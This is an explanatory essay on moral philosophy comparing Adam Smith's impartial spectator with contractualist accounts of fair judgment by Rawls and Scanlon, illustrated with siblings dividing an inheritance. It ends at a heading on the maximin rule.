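# Adam Smith's impartial spectator and contractualist accounts of fair judgment

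## Two ways to reach a fair judgment: asking an outsider and seeking agreement

In the moral philosophy of Adam Smith (1723–1790), the impartial spectator is a well-informed bystander with no stake in a matter, whose approval or disapproval sets the standard for judging it. Contractualism is a family of theories that derive moral or political principles from what suitably placed people would agree to, or could not reasonably reject. In *The Idea of Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2009) compared these two accounts of how to judge fairly, likening Smith's method to fair arbitration and the contract method to fair negotiation.

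People use both methods in everyday disputes. Suppose a brother and sister inherit their father's house, worth £300,000, and £100,000 in savings, and must divide them. The sister lived in the house for six years and nursed him. The brother rents a flat for a family of five. She wants the house and half the savings; he wants an equal split by value. They could ask an old family friend who gains nothing either way. The friend hears them both out and says what looks fair to her: the sister keeps the house, the brother gets the savings, and the sister pays him a further £60,000. That is £40,000 less than an equal split would require, because she thinks the sister deserves something for six years of nursing. Or the brother and sister could bargain between themselves until they reach terms they both accept, perhaps a payment of £75,000 over ten years.

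If the friend's £60,000 is fair, it is fair because of her reasons and her lack of any stake, and it would stay fair even if both siblings rejected it. The £75,000 rests on the siblings' acceptance and needs no one else's approval. Either method can fail. The friend may never have learned how hard the nursing was. The brother may take a low offer because his rent is due, in which case his acceptance is better evidence that he needs money than that the offer is fair. Philosophers have mostly dealt with these failures by imagining an ideal version of each method. Smith imagined a bystander who knows the facts, and contract theorists imagine conditions of agreement under which nobody can exploit anyone else's need.

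### Impartiality, indifference and ignorance

In ordinary speech, an impartial person is someone whose judgment is not affected by their own interests or those of family and friends. The philosophical concept is wider. Bernard Gert, whose definition is central to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), held that a person is impartial toward a group in some respect if their actions in that respect are not influenced at all by which members gain or lose. Impartiality is therefore always in a particular respect and toward a particular group. A professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee can be impartial among the candidates by looking only at merit, and impartial among her children by giving them equal care regardless of merit, while still favouring her own children over everyone else's.

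A choice can meet Gert's condition and still wrong someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example close to the inheritance case, in which a parent must give an heirloom to one of two sons, Bill or Phil, and has promised it to Phil several times. A coin toss would satisfy the definition, since neither son's gain would influence the choice, but it would wrong Phil because it ignores the promise. Smith and the contractualists are concerned with a more demanding kind of impartiality, which requires both freedom from bias toward one's own interests and proper consideration of the claims on each side.

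A judge can be impartial without being indifferent, though people easily confuse the two. The family friend has nothing to gain from the estate, but she may care a great deal about both siblings, and if she did not care at all she might not bother to work out an answer. Critics have raised this worry about ideal observer theories, which define moral terms by the reactions of an imagined judge who knows all the facts and is perfectly impartial. In 1952, Roderick Firth described an observer with no particular interests and no emotions. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that it is not clear why a purely disinterested being would support a moral system at all. The objection applies less to Smith's spectator, because he judges by imaginatively sharing the feelings of the people involved.

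Ignorance is a different defect from bias. A stranger who had never heard about the nursing might split the estate down the middle without bias and still get it wrong. Kawall (2013), in *Ideal Observer Theories*, lists false beliefs, missing information and bias in one's own favour as separate sources of moral error. The distinction matters because correcting one can make another worse, since the people who know most about a quarrel are usually in it. D. D. Raphael and A. L. Macfie, who edited the Glasgow Edition of Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, find the same tension in his account of conscience. A real onlooker tends to lack facts that the person acting has, but the person acting may remain partial to herself even when she imagines how an onlooker would see her. The American philosopher John Rawls later used one kind of ignorance to make judgment fair. He imagined people who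 choose principles fairly because none of them knows which place in society will be their own.

### Arbitration, negotiation and the people outside the room

In ordinary arbitration, the people in a dispute hand it to an outsider and agree in advance to accept the decision. In negotiation, they settle it themselves through offers and concessions, and all of them must accept the terms. An arbitrator can therefore impose an answer that one side hates, whereas a negotiator can always refuse to sign. The other side's offers depend partly on how much it fears that refusal.

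The family friend is an arbitrator only if the siblings have agreed to be bound by her figure. Otherwise she is an adviser, which is the role Sen had in mind. He wanted outsiders to be heard, and he said explicitly that Smith never meant to let them make the decision.

A party is a person or group with a stake in the matter who takes part in settling it, and an outsider is anyone else. The brother and sister are the parties. A lodger who rents the attic and would have to move if they sold also has a stake, perhaps a bigger one than the brother's, but she takes no part in the decision, so she is an affected outsider. The family friend is an unaffected outsider.

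The siblings have reason to listen to both women, but for different reasons. The lodger can complain that other people are deciding what happens to her home without her. Her stake in the outcome gives the complaint its force, but it is also a reason to be wary of her opinion about who should get the house. The friend has no complaint if nobody asks her, but the siblings lose by not asking, since she might notice something they have both missed. Perhaps they have always assumed that a daughter nurses for free.

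A contract theorist can respond to the lodger's case by including her as a party to the agreement. This doesn't help with the friend, because she has nothing to bargain over and including her would not make her observation any more or less true. Sen makes a similar distinction among people in other countries. Those whose lives are shaped by a country's wars and trade policies have a claim to be heard because they are affected. People unaffected by those policies may still help that society see past its own parochial habits.

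### Smith's book and its six editions

Smith is now better known for *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), but he was a professor of moral philosophy when he first wrote about the spectator. He took the chair of logic at Glasgow in 1751 and moved a year later to the chair of moral philosophy, once held by his teacher Francis Hutcheson. *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* grew out of his lectures on ethics and came out in 1759. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith (1723—1790)*, he thought it the better of his two books.

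The spectator was a familiar device by then. Hutcheson had tied moral approval to what a spectator feels on seeing an action, and so had Smith's friend David Hume. Raphael and Macfie locate Smith's originality in using the spectator to explain how people judge their own conduct and where their sense of duty comes from.

Six editions appeared in Smith's lifetime, in 1759, 1761, 1767, 1774, 1781 and 1790, but only those of 1761 and 1790 changed the book much. A good deal of the rewriting responded to an objection that Sir Gilbert Elliot had raised to the first edition. His letter has not survived, but Raphael and Macfie reconstruct its point from Smith's reply: if conscience reflects the attitudes of society, how can it ever differ from popular opinion, let alone be superior to it? Smith answered in the second edition that an imagined spectator can be free of the ignorance and distorted perspective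 that mislead real ones. He still held then that conscience draws much of its authority from public opinion, but by 1790 he trusted public opinion less. He removed the earlier passage and wrote that the two tribunals of conscience and public opinion, though alike, rest on principles that are "in reality different and distinct".

The sixth edition appeared in May 1790, about two months before Smith died. It has an entirely new Part VI on the character of virtue, and a new chapter on how admiration for the rich and the great corrupts moral judgment. Smith also added a short paragraph on what measures the fitness of a feeling to its situation. He complained that no rival system had supplied such a measure, and he found it only in "the sympathetic feelings of the impartial and well-informed spectator". Raphael and Macfie based the Glasgow Edition on this text, so it presents Smith's final views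 after thirty years of revision.

AdamSmithWorks' *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* (2020) finds a range of spectators in Smith's final text of 1790. At one end is someone like a neighbour who sees a couple bickering on an evening walk. The neighbour is impartial only in having no material involvement, and has as much local bias as anyone else in town. At the other end is a God-like figure with superhuman knowledge and goodwill toward all humankind. On this reading, the fairness of a judgment depends heavily on which spectator a person consults.

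### The contract tradition

The idea of a social contract is older than Smith's book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* traces its recognisably modern form to Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, while Wikipedia's *Contractualism* begins its list of contract theorists with Hugo Grotius in 1625. John Locke (1689), Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1762) and Immanuel Kant (1797) each reworked the idea. They all hold that if everyone subject to a set of social arrangements agrees to them, that agreement counts in the arrangements' favour, for instance by showing that they are legitimate or that people have a duty to obey them. Hobbes emphasised the duty, holding that covenants bind the people who make them. After Kant the idea largely fell into disrepute, until Rawls revived it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

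Older contract theorists mainly wanted to know why a person must obey the state. The economist James Buchanan observed in the 1960s that recent contract theorists treated this as a separate question from which institutions would benefit everyone and last. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a veil of ignorance about their own position in it. T. M. Scanlon, in an essay of 1982 and then in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), did without the veil and asked which rules no one could reasonably reject. Neither supposed that people had ever actually met to make such an agreement. Sen calls Rawls's theory contractarian and Scanlon's contractualist, but "contractualism" in its broad sense covers both.

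The contract tradition's most distinctive claim is that a rule is justified by the fact that everyone would agree to it or, in Scanlon's version, that no one could reasonably reject it. On many other views, a rule is right for some independent reason, and people ought to accept it for that reason. If the siblings would both accept £75,000 under decent conditions, then on the contract view there is no further fact about the true price of six years' nursing for that figure to match or miss. The family friend, by contrast, was trying to get the figure right when she named £60,000.

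### Where the two methods part

Smith's method and the contract method differ on whose judgment counts, what the judge should know, and whether the method has to yield one complete answer.

Smith allows the judge to be a person from anywhere. Sen points out that Smith first told his readers to examine their conduct as "an impartial spectator" would, and in a later edition as "any other fair and impartial spectator" would. Contractualists give the judgment to the people who will have to live under the principle. They have a serious reason for this, since those who bear the burdens of a rule have a standing that bystanders lack, including the friend, who will not be paying the £60,000.

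Smith wanted his spectator to be well informed, while Rawls denied his choosers the facts that would let them favour themselves. Scanlon, though a contractualist like Rawls, is nearer to Smith on this point, because his test refers to "informed, unforced general agreement".

The two methods differ in completeness. The siblings need a single figure for the brother's payment, which successful bargaining produces but consulting outsiders often does not. Three fair-minded friends might suggest £50,000, £60,000 and £90,000 while all agreeing that any of these is better than leaving the brother with nothing. Their shared judgment is a partial ordering, which ranks some options above others and leaves the remaining pairs unranked. Sen accepts this, arguing that people can agree to abolish slavery without agreeing on a complete account of justice. Rawls wanted principles on which a society could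 build its basic institutions, and a partial ordering may not be enough for that.

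## How Smith's impartial spectator judges

Smith's spectator judges by imagining himself in the situation of each person involved, noticing what he feels there, and comparing it with what they feel. Smith builds his accounts of conscience, justice and moral rules on that comparison. The family friend had no formula for turning six years of nursing into a payment of £60,000, and Smith does not supply one. Readers cite *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* by part, section, chapter and paragraph, so I.i.3.1 is the first paragraph of Part I, section i, chapter 3. Part III has no sections, so III.3.4 is the fourth paragraph of its third chapter.

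### Sympathy and approval

Sympathy, in Smith's sense, means sharing another person's feeling by imagining oneself in their situation. Smith extended the word beyond pity to fellow-feeling with "any passion whatever" (I.i.1.5), including joy, gratitude and anger. Sympathy depends on imagination because the senses can't convey what another person feels. A man whose brother is on the rack feels none of the pain himself and can form an idea of it only by picturing what he would feel in the same place (I.i.1.2). What he then feels resembles his brother's agony but is weaker.

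Sympathy depends more on knowing the situation than on seeing the emotion. When a stranger rages at someone, onlookers tend to side with the target until they learn what provoked the anger (I.i.1.7). Spectators can also feel things that the person they sympathize with does not. They blush for a man who is too rude to notice his own rudeness (I.i.1.10), and they pity the dead, who feel nothing (I.i.1.13).

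Samuel Fleischacker, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith’s Moral and Political Philosophy*, contrasts Smith's account with Hume's view that feelings usually pass directly from one person to another, as one vibrating string sets off others. He calls Hume's a contagion account and Smith's a projection account. A bystander who merely caught a man's anger would not learn whether the man had reason to be angry. Smith's spectator forms his own feeling by considering the facts, so he has something to compare with the man's anger.

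The comparison produces approval or disapproval. Smith holds that approving of a feeling as suited to its cause is the same as noticing that one fully shares it (I.i.3.1). A feeling that passes this test has propriety, his word for the fitness of a feeling or act to the situation that prompts it. Suppose the brother is furious that his sister wants the house. The friend pictures the rented flat and the five people in it, and feels worried but not furious. She approves of his worry and thinks his fury excessive. Smith accepts her use of her own reactions as the measure because people have no other. They judge other people's eyesight and reasoning by their own (I.i.3.10).

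Approval doesn't always need a fresh effort of imagination. If we pass a weeping stranger and hear that his father has just died, we approve of his grief even when we are too busy to feel any of it, because we know from experience that we would share it if we stopped to consider his situation (I.i.3.4). We are relying on our knowledge of how bystanders feel once they have thought a case through. The philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in *Sentiments and Spectators*, distinguishes this knowledge from a prediction of how we would react if the trouble were our own. The friend might admit that she would be as furious as the brother if her own family lived in that flat, and still find that, as a bystander, she can't go along with his fury.

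Smith had written that people are always pleased when they can sympathise, but Hume objected soon after the book came out that sharing someone's grief is painful. Smith replied in the second edition by distinguishing two feelings (I.iii.1.9). A guest at a funeral shares the widow's sorrow, and he also notices with satisfaction that his feeling matches hers. For Smith, approval is that satisfaction, which is pleasant even when the shared feeling is painful.

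People judge acts by their effects as well as by their causes. Smith uses "merit" and "demerit" for the qualities that make an act deserve reward or punishment, and he says they depend on the good or harm that the feeling behind the act aims at or tends to produce (I.i.3.7). Sayre-McCord explains that the spectator judges merit by putting himself in the place of the people the act helps or hurts and seeing whether he shares their gratitude or resentment.

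### Bringing a feeling down to a pitch others can share

Two people can look at a painting from the same position and still be friends if they disagree about it (I.i.4.2–5). An injury is different because it has happened to only one of them. The spectator should try to take in the whole case, down to its smallest details (I.i.4.6), but he will usually feel less than the sufferer because he keeps remembering that he is safe. The sufferer knows this and badly wants other people to feel with him, but Smith says he can get this only by lowering his passion to a level they can reach (I.i.4.7). The two feelings will never be identical, but they can harmonise like different notes in a chord, and Smith thinks social life needs no more than that.

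The sufferer calms himself by imagining how his trouble looks to people who are not in it, and he takes on some of their coolness (I.i.4.8). Smith thinks he actually becomes calmer, rather than just acting calm out of good manners. A friend's visit calms us, an acquaintance's calms us more, and a roomful of strangers calms us most, because we expect the least indulgence from them (I.i.4.9). Smith says this effort to feel less is the source of self-command, while the spectator's effort to feel more is the source of compassion (I.i.5.1).

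A person can also feel too little. A man who barely resents a serious injury strikes the spectator as lacking spirit, so propriety lies at a middle pitch, which is higher for some feelings than for others (I.ii.intro.1–2). The pitch depends on how easily other people can enter into the feeling, which is a weakness in the method. Smith observes that losing a leg is generally a worse calamity than losing a mistress, yet only the lost mistress makes a good tragedy (I.ii.1.7), because people imagine heartbreak far better than bodily pain. A spectator who reacts this way is partly measuring how easy a hardship is to picture. He could give less weight to the sister's six years of lifting and washing a sick man than to the brother's cramped flat, which anyone can picture. Close attention to detail would help, but a spectator who has never cared for a sick person may not know which details to ask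 about.

### How people come to judge themselves

In Smith's account, people begin by judging others and only later judge themselves in the same way. A person who grew up alone could no more think about the rights and wrongs of his own conduct than about the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror for either (III.1.3). Other people provide that mirror, since their expressions and behaviour show him whether they share his feelings. He finds that they criticise him as freely as he criticises them, and he starts trying to see himself as they do (III.1.5).

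To judge his own conduct, a person has to divide himself, in a sense, into two people, one who examines and one whose conduct is examined (III.1.6). The examiner applies the usual test by looking at the conduct from an onlooker's position. He approves of it if he can go along with the motives behind it and condemns it if he can't.

Real onlookers are an unreliable guide to one's own conduct, and Sayre-McCord reconstructs how people come to judge themselves through an imagined onlooker instead. Nothing a person does will please everybody, and some of the approval he gets is for things he didn't do, so he has to decide whose approval to care about. He discounts people who misunderstand his situation or his response to it, and people whose own stake would sway them. He is left with what Smith calls a "fair and impartial spectator" (III.1.2), who need not be anyone he has met.

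Smith sets modest requirements for the impartial spectator. Sayre-McCord notes that the spectator must understand the particular people involved, including their circumstances and intentions, and have no personal stake. A disinterested friend could meet these conditions after a few long conversations. Smith does not require the spectator to know every fact or foresee long-term consequences, as later writers required of an ideal observer, or to care equally about everyone the act might affect.

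### Praise, praiseworthiness and the man within the breast

Smith argues that people want to deserve approval as well as receive it. If they wanted only to receive it, the imagined spectator would just help them predict what others will approve of. Praise is the favourable opinion that others actually have, while a person is praiseworthy if he is a proper object of that opinion, whether or not anyone holds it (III.2.1, III.2.25). When we enjoy praise for something we never did, we are enjoying a mistake, since the admirer "applauds not us, but another person" (III.2.4). Smith thinks society needs people to have both desires, because people who wanted only approval would learn only to fake virtue and hide vice (III.2.7).

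Other people's opinions still matter, partly as evidence. Smith claims that we care about them in proportion to our own uncertainty (III.2.16), and he supports this by comparing poets with mathematicians. Poets can never be sure that a poem is good, and Racine was so hurt by the cool reception of his *Phaedra* that he gave up writing for the stage. The two greatest mathematicians Smith had known seemed untroubled when the public ignored their work, because mathematicians can be sure of a proof (III.2.19–20). Smith also describes a man who bribes the judges in his own lawsuit. The man may win, but he can no longer learn from the verdict whether he was in the right (III.2.24). Approval gained by flattery or deceit is likewise worthless as evidence.

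Conscience, which Smith calls "the man within the breast", is the imagined spectator judging one's own conduct. Smith compares public opinion to a lower court whose judgments we can appeal to the higher court of our own conscience (III.2.32). The only grounds he gives are that other people may have praised or blamed us for an act we did not commit or a motive that did not influence us. We usually know more about both than they do. He gives no ground here for appealing against the values by which they judge.

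The higher court can falter even on questions of fact. When everyone else loudly condemns a person, Smith says, the man within gives his verdict "with fear and hesitation". His example is Calas, who was executed in Toulouse for murdering his son, though he was innocent. With his last breath, Calas seemed to protest less against the cruelty of the punishment than against the disgrace. When a monk urged him to confess, he asked whether the monk could really believe him guilty (III.2.11). Smith thinks that a person in this position can find comfort only by appealing to God (III.2.33). So although Smith had come to separate conscience from public opinion in principle, he never claimed that conscience could always withstand unanimous condemnation.

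### The distant earthquake and the lost finger

We also rely on conscience to weigh one person's interests against another's. Smith compares the difficulty to judging size by sight. From his desk, the woods and mountains outside fill only a small window and look smaller than his room. He can compare their real sizes only by imagining himself about equally far from both (III.3.2). Self-interest distorts our judgment in the same way, making a small loss of our own seem larger than a stranger's ruin. To correct for this, we must view both interests "with the eyes of a third person" who has no special tie to anyone involved (III.3.3).

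If the brother imagined only his sister's position, he might end up sharing her bias. An impartial spectator is a third person who enters into both positions and compares them from outside both.

Smith then gives an extreme example of this distortion. He imagines that an earthquake swallows up China and a humane man in Europe hears the news. The man expresses his sorrow, reflects on how precarious life is, perhaps considers the effects on trade, and goes back to his business. If he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight, but he sleeps soundly after the deaths of a hundred million people he has never seen. Smith asks whether such a man would be willing to let them all die to save his finger, and answers that the world has never produced such a villain (III.3.4).

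The man's sound sleep shows that natural feeling stays badly out of proportion even in decent people, though they can still act on a fair comparison, as he does when he refuses the trade. Smith thinks benevolence is far too feeble to overcome strong self-love, and credits the refusal instead to "reason, principle, conscience", through which the man recognises that he is only one of the multitude and no better than anyone else in it. He refuses because he loves what is honourable and thinks he would deserve everyone's hatred if he made the trade.

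Raphael and Macfie argue that this is consistent with a theory that starts from sympathy, because Smith uses sympathy to explain how people judge and treats what moves them to act as a separate question. Smith had also already separated the wish for praise from the wish to deserve it, so the man need not be sparing a hundred million people for the sake of his good name. Smith says that a person who commits a terrible crime would feel its horror even if he were certain that nobody would ever find out (III.2.9), so secrecy would not make the trade acceptable.

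Smith does not conclude that the European should have lain awake. He mocks moralists who want everyone to be miserable as long as anyone is suffering, and asks why people should trouble themselves about "the world in the moon" (III.3.9). His spectator insists on some partiality. A man who grieved no more for his own father than for anyone else's would seem a bad son (III.3.13). The spectator demands strict fairness when a person's own conduct affects other people's happiness. This was reasonable enough in 1759, when Europeans could do little about an earthquake in China. Under the same rule, people who can send help have a greater obligation.

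### Resentment, justice and the race

Smith's account of justice starts from resentment, the anger a person feels toward someone who has injured him. Smith thinks nature gave people resentment only for defence (II.ii.1.4). A spectator shares it when someone has done real harm from a motive the spectator can't go along with. If the motive was blameless, or if the sufferer has merely missed out on a kindness, the spectator may feel sorry for him but will not want anyone punished.

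This gives Smith a way to tell which duties people may enforce. A man who could help a benefactor in need but refuses is guilty of what Smith calls "the blackest ingratitude", and every impartial spectator will condemn him. Yet nobody may force him to help, because he has done no positive harm (II.ii.1.3). Spectators do approve of using force against a thief or an attacker, both to stop the injury and to punish it (II.ii.1.5). Smith allows one exception for governments, which may, for instance, compel parents to support their children, but he warns that lawmakers who push such duties too far will destroy liberty (II.ii.1.8).

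A spectator can therefore hold two opinions about the same person. The friend might think that the brother ought to recognise the nursing but that nobody may force him to. If he had emptied his father's savings account before the funeral, though, she would be glad to see his sister call the police.

Smith's best-known illustration is a race for wealth and honours, in which a man may strain "every nerve and every muscle" to get ahead of his rivals. If he jostles one of them or throws him down, the spectators turn against him (II.ii.2.1). They can share his wish to win, since they know that everyone cares most about his own success. But they see the other runner as just as good as he is, so they can't share the preference for himself that led him to hurt that runner. The impartial spectator thus lets people put their own success first, but not injure others to achieve it.

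Smith says that no one may hurt another person for his own benefit, "though the benefit to the one should be much greater than the hurt" to the other. A poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if the money would help him far more than the loss would hurt its owner (III.3.6). The spectator can ask a man to sacrifice a great interest of his own for a still greater interest of others (III.3.4), but he can't approve of the man forcing that sacrifice on someone else.

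Smith gives two reasons for the ban, of unequal strength. The first is that the thief is no better than his neighbour. That is true, but if the two men count equally, it is not obvious why the larger gain shouldn't outweigh the smaller loss. The spectator's method helps here, because he asks whether he can go along with the thief's motive instead of adding up gains and losses. If he can't, he shares the victim's resentment. But a spectator who thoroughly imagined being hungry might well go along with a man who stole bread. The ban would then have to rest on Smith's second reason, that the security of society depends on people keeping such rules.

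### How particular judgments become general rules

People find it hardest to consult the spectator when they need him most. Before they act, their passions keep pulling them back to their own point of view, and they only briefly glimpse how the matter would look to anyone else (III.4.3). Afterwards they are calmer, but they hate to think badly of themselves and often look away from the evidence. Smith compares honest self-examination to a surgeon operating on his own body (III.4.4). He also uses self-deceit to argue against Hutcheson's belief in a special moral sense. He reasons that such a sense would perceive people's own passions most clearly, so they would judge themselves more accurately than they judge others, but in fact they judge themselves less accurately (III.4.5).

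General rules are the remedy for times when we can't trust ourselves to judge our own conduct. We form them when we see other people do things that shock us, hear everyone around us express the same disgust, and resolve never to do anything of the sort (III.4.7). Smith insists that judgments about particular cases come before the rule. A man who watches someone murder a trusting friend is horrified without needing to recall a law against killing, and any rule he later forms will rest on that horror (III.4.8). When he has to judge his own conduct, the rule lets him rely on a judgment he made about someone else, when he had nothing to gain.

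The rules are only as reliable as the reactions they are based on. When the people around us share our reaction to an act, their agreement helps convince us that we have judged it correctly, so a prejudice that custom has taught everyone can also become part of the rule.

They also vary in precision. Smith likens the rules of justice to the rules of grammar, which a writer can follow exactly. He likens the rules of the other virtues to critics' advice on writing elegantly, which gives only a general idea of what to aim at (III.6). A rule can require the brother to repay a loan of £5,000, but no rule can set what gratitude for six years of nursing is worth in pounds. This is one reason why three fair-minded friends might name three different figures.

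### Impartiality as a skill

Smith believed that people learn impartiality by practice. He says they learn to control their feelings about their own troubles through the habit of attending to a real or imagined spectator, and that clever argument does little to help (III.3.21). The training starts at school. Parents put up with a small child's tantrums, but classmates don't, and the child learns to moderate its feelings because it wants them to like it (III.3.22).

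Adults differ in how much self-command they have. A weak man composes himself when a visitor arrives but loses his composure almost at once. A firmer man keeps it until the visit is over (III.3.23–24). Someone with long experience of misfortune and conflict behaves in nearly the same way whether or not anyone is there. He has consulted the imagined spectator so often that he almost becomes him, and hardly feels anything except as the spectator would direct (III.3.25). Yet in the first shock of a disaster, even he sees his situation from both his own view and the spectator's, and it takes all his strength to act on the spectator's (III.3.28).

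Judging oneself impartially takes practice, and the people around us affect how well we do it. Smith says the impartial spectator, whom he calls "the man within the breast", often has to be awakened by a real spectator. Strangers do this better than friends because they make fewer allowances (III.3.38). He advises people in trouble to spend time with those who know and care nothing about it (III.3.39).

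A good spectator needs both feeling for others and self-command, which develop under different conditions. People learn to feel for others most easily when they are comfortable and at leisure, but they learn self-command from danger and hardship. A soldier who has repeatedly had to refuse mercy may become very steady and lose much of his humanity (III.3.37). If Smith is right, experience alone doesn't make someone a better judge. He based these claims on his own observation of human character, without measurements, but researchers could test them.

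The company of partial people can also undo the training. When two countries are at war, the only impartial spectators are neutral nations, and they are too far away for anyone to care what they think. Each citizen wants the approval of his fellow citizens, who share his hatreds, so an ambassador who cheats the enemy is applauded at home (III.3.42). Factions within a country are worse. A few people may keep their judgment, but both sides distrust them for it, and they are among the least influential in the society (III.3.43).

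### Does the theory describe judgment or guide it?

Much of this reads like psychology, and some scholars think it is nothing else. In a note to II.i.5, Smith wrote that he was investigating a matter of fact, the principles on which weak and imperfect human beings actually judge, rather than those a perfect being would use. T. D. Campbell (1971) and Raphael (2007) both read the work as a descriptive contribution to psychology or sociology. On that reading, Smith explains how people come to have a conscience but does not show that they ought to follow it. He would then hardly be a rival to the contractualists, who argue about which principles are justified.

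Fleischacker, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rejects this reading because it is hard to reconcile with the book's many moral verdicts and overlooks Smith's view that anyone should reach a verdict by examining the details from an impartial position. This also applies to how we should judge our own moral faculties. A careful description of how they work also shows how they go wrong, which helps people avoid the errors. On Fleischacker's interpretation, Smith believes that no deeper foundation for moral practice is available, and that people can justify or criticise the practice only from within it.

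Sayre-McCord accepts the note but still finds a standard in the theory. He compares moral judgments with judgments of shape. Nobody could explain why people judge some things to be circular without saying what makes a thing circular rather than square. In the same way, Smith can't explain why people judge an act to be proper without saying what would make that judgment correct, and his answer is the approval of an impartial spectator. A complete description of moral judgment therefore has to include the standard people are trying to meet, though this doesn't prove that any particular judgment is correct.

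Smith's spectator has some odd reactions, which make it harder to say whether that standard is a good one. Smith notes that people punish a failed attempt at a crime less than a successful one, although the intention was the same (II.iii.2.4). They would mildly punish someone for carelessly throwing a large stone over a wall into a street, but punish him very severely if it happened to kill a passer-by (II.iii.2.8). Smith says that luck influences even the impartial spectator to some degree (II.iii.2.2). He argues that this influence is useful because if people resented bad intentions as much as bad acts, they would start punishing one another for their thoughts (II.iii.3.2).

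Sayre-McCord thinks that defence does not make usefulness the real standard and the spectator merely a means to it, though it seems to. He argues that people have to examine their moral standards using the standards they already have, and that an impartial spectator gives some weight to usefulness among other considerations. He finds support in Smith's answer to Hutcheson, who had said that we can no more call the moral sense good or evil than call eyesight black or white. Smith replied that if we saw a man cheering at a tyrant's barbarous execution of an innocent victim, we would certainly call the man's moral faculties depraved (VII.iii.3.9). We can therefore criticize a moral standard on moral grounds, and a standard that fails its own test needs to change.

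The case for reading Smith as a guide to judgment is stronger. When he tells people to compare interests through the eyes of a third person, he is recommending a method, and he describes at length what happens to those who neglect it. But his guidance is addressed to people who already want to deserve approval, and it offers little to someone who doesn't. Self-examination may also miss a fault because, as Sayre-McCord concedes, a standard can pass its own test and still be defective. For example, the brother and sister could both examine the belief that daughters nurse for free and honestly find nothing wrong with it.

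## How contractualists derive fair principles from agreement

A contractualist would test the belief that daughters should nurse for free by asking whether a daughter bound by that rule could reasonably object to it. Her objection counts no matter how many other people the rule suits, because contractualists want a rule that each person bound by it could accept.

The case for this demand is strongest where people can't leave. Someone who dislikes a chess club's rules can resign. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) points out that people are born into a particular position in a particular society, which shapes what they can expect from life. They didn't choose to join, but if they would have agreed to its principles under fair conditions, he thinks their society comes as close to a voluntary scheme as any society can. He also denies that a greater good for many people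 can make up for a loss of freedom for some. A government that bans a small sect's worship owes the believers a reason they could accept, and the majority's pleasure is not such a reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* adds a reason specific to democracies. Citizens disagree about religion and morality, and they have no common authority to tell them what justice requires. To be free and equal, they need principles that each of them can endorse.

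Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. A brother who would have agreed last year to give his sister a discount does not therefore owe her one today. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls meant the imagined agreement to show what follows from convictions people already hold, not to create new obligations. Someone who thinks the rich should not design the tax system to suit themselves has a reason to care what people would choose if they didn't know how rich they were. The argument can therefore be no stronger than the convictions it starts from.

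### The original position and the veil of ignorance

In Rawls's imagined meeting, the original position, the parties choose only the principles for the basic structure of a society: its constitution, its economy and property law, and the family. In his later work, each party acts as a trustee for one citizen. The parties are contemporaries, so to protect other generations Rawls requires them to choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

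The veil of ignorance hides from the parties their class, talents, religion and aims in life. They also don't know whether they enjoy taking risks, how rich their society is or which generation they belong to. They do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, and they know that goods are moderately scarce and that people's aims conflict. To have a basis for choosing principles, they assume that they will want what Rawls calls primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social conditions of self-respect, because these are useful for almost any plan of life.

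Rawls explains the veil with the example of taxes that pay for welfare. A man who knew he was wealthy might find it rational to propose that such taxes are unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would probably propose the opposite. Behind the veil, nobody knows which terms would favor him, so nobody has reason to propose principles that suit his own position or can hold out for better terms. All the parties have the same information and reason in the same way, so Rawls says we can treat the agreement as the choice of one person picked at random.

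Jean Hampton and David Gauthier both concluded that the choice in Rawls's original position is not really an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues in reply that some agreements, such as marriages, are mutual commitments rather than trades. Each party binds herself on condition that the others do, and she may agree only to principles she could honestly uphold whatever social position she ended up in. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping such a promise the "strains of commitment". A person choosing for herself alone might gamble, lose and resent the result, but a party who foresees that resentment can't agree in good faith.

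The parties are mutually disinterested, which means they don't try to advance one another's interests. They aren't necessarily selfish, since they may find once the veil lifts that they are devoted to their children or their church. Rawls wants to assume as little affection as possible, because people need principles of justice mainly when affection fails to settle their disputes. Benevolence is also hard to specify, since Rawls would have to decide whether a party cares about others half as much as about herself, or a fifth as much. He argues that disinterest and the veil together serve the same purpose as benevolence, because a party who doesn't know who she will turn out to be can protect herself only by considering everyone's interests.

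### Equal liberties and the difference principle

A party behind the veil can't reasonably expect more than an equal share and has no reason to accept less. Rawls therefore has the parties begin with equal liberties, fair equality of opportunity and equal incomes. They then ask whether any inequality would improve on this. Suppose that paying surgeons more persuades enough people to train as surgeons, and everyone ends up better off. The parties are not envious, so they have no reason to refuse. But because they started from equality, those who gain least have "so to speak, a veto" over any inequality.

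This reasoning leads to two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of conscience, freedom of speech and the right to vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions that everyone has a fair chance to reach, and only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The last condition is the difference principle. Suppose one economy pays everyone £20,000, a second pays the poorest £25,000 and the richest £60,000, and a third pays the poorest £24,000 and the richest £100,000. The difference principle favours the second economy. The first principle has priority over the second, so once a society can secure the basic liberties, it may not trade them for higher incomes.

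These principles can require different institutions in different societies. In *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice*, Valentini (2010) gives the example of affirmative action, which fair equality of opportunity might require in a racially prejudiced society and rule out in one without prejudice.

Under the difference principle, whether the better-off may gain a billion dollars could depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. Rawls acknowledges this awkward consequence but replies that the case won't arise, because equal liberties, open careers and competitive markets tend to keep inequalities from growing so large. If this prediction about economies is false, the principle looks less attractive.

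### The maximin rule

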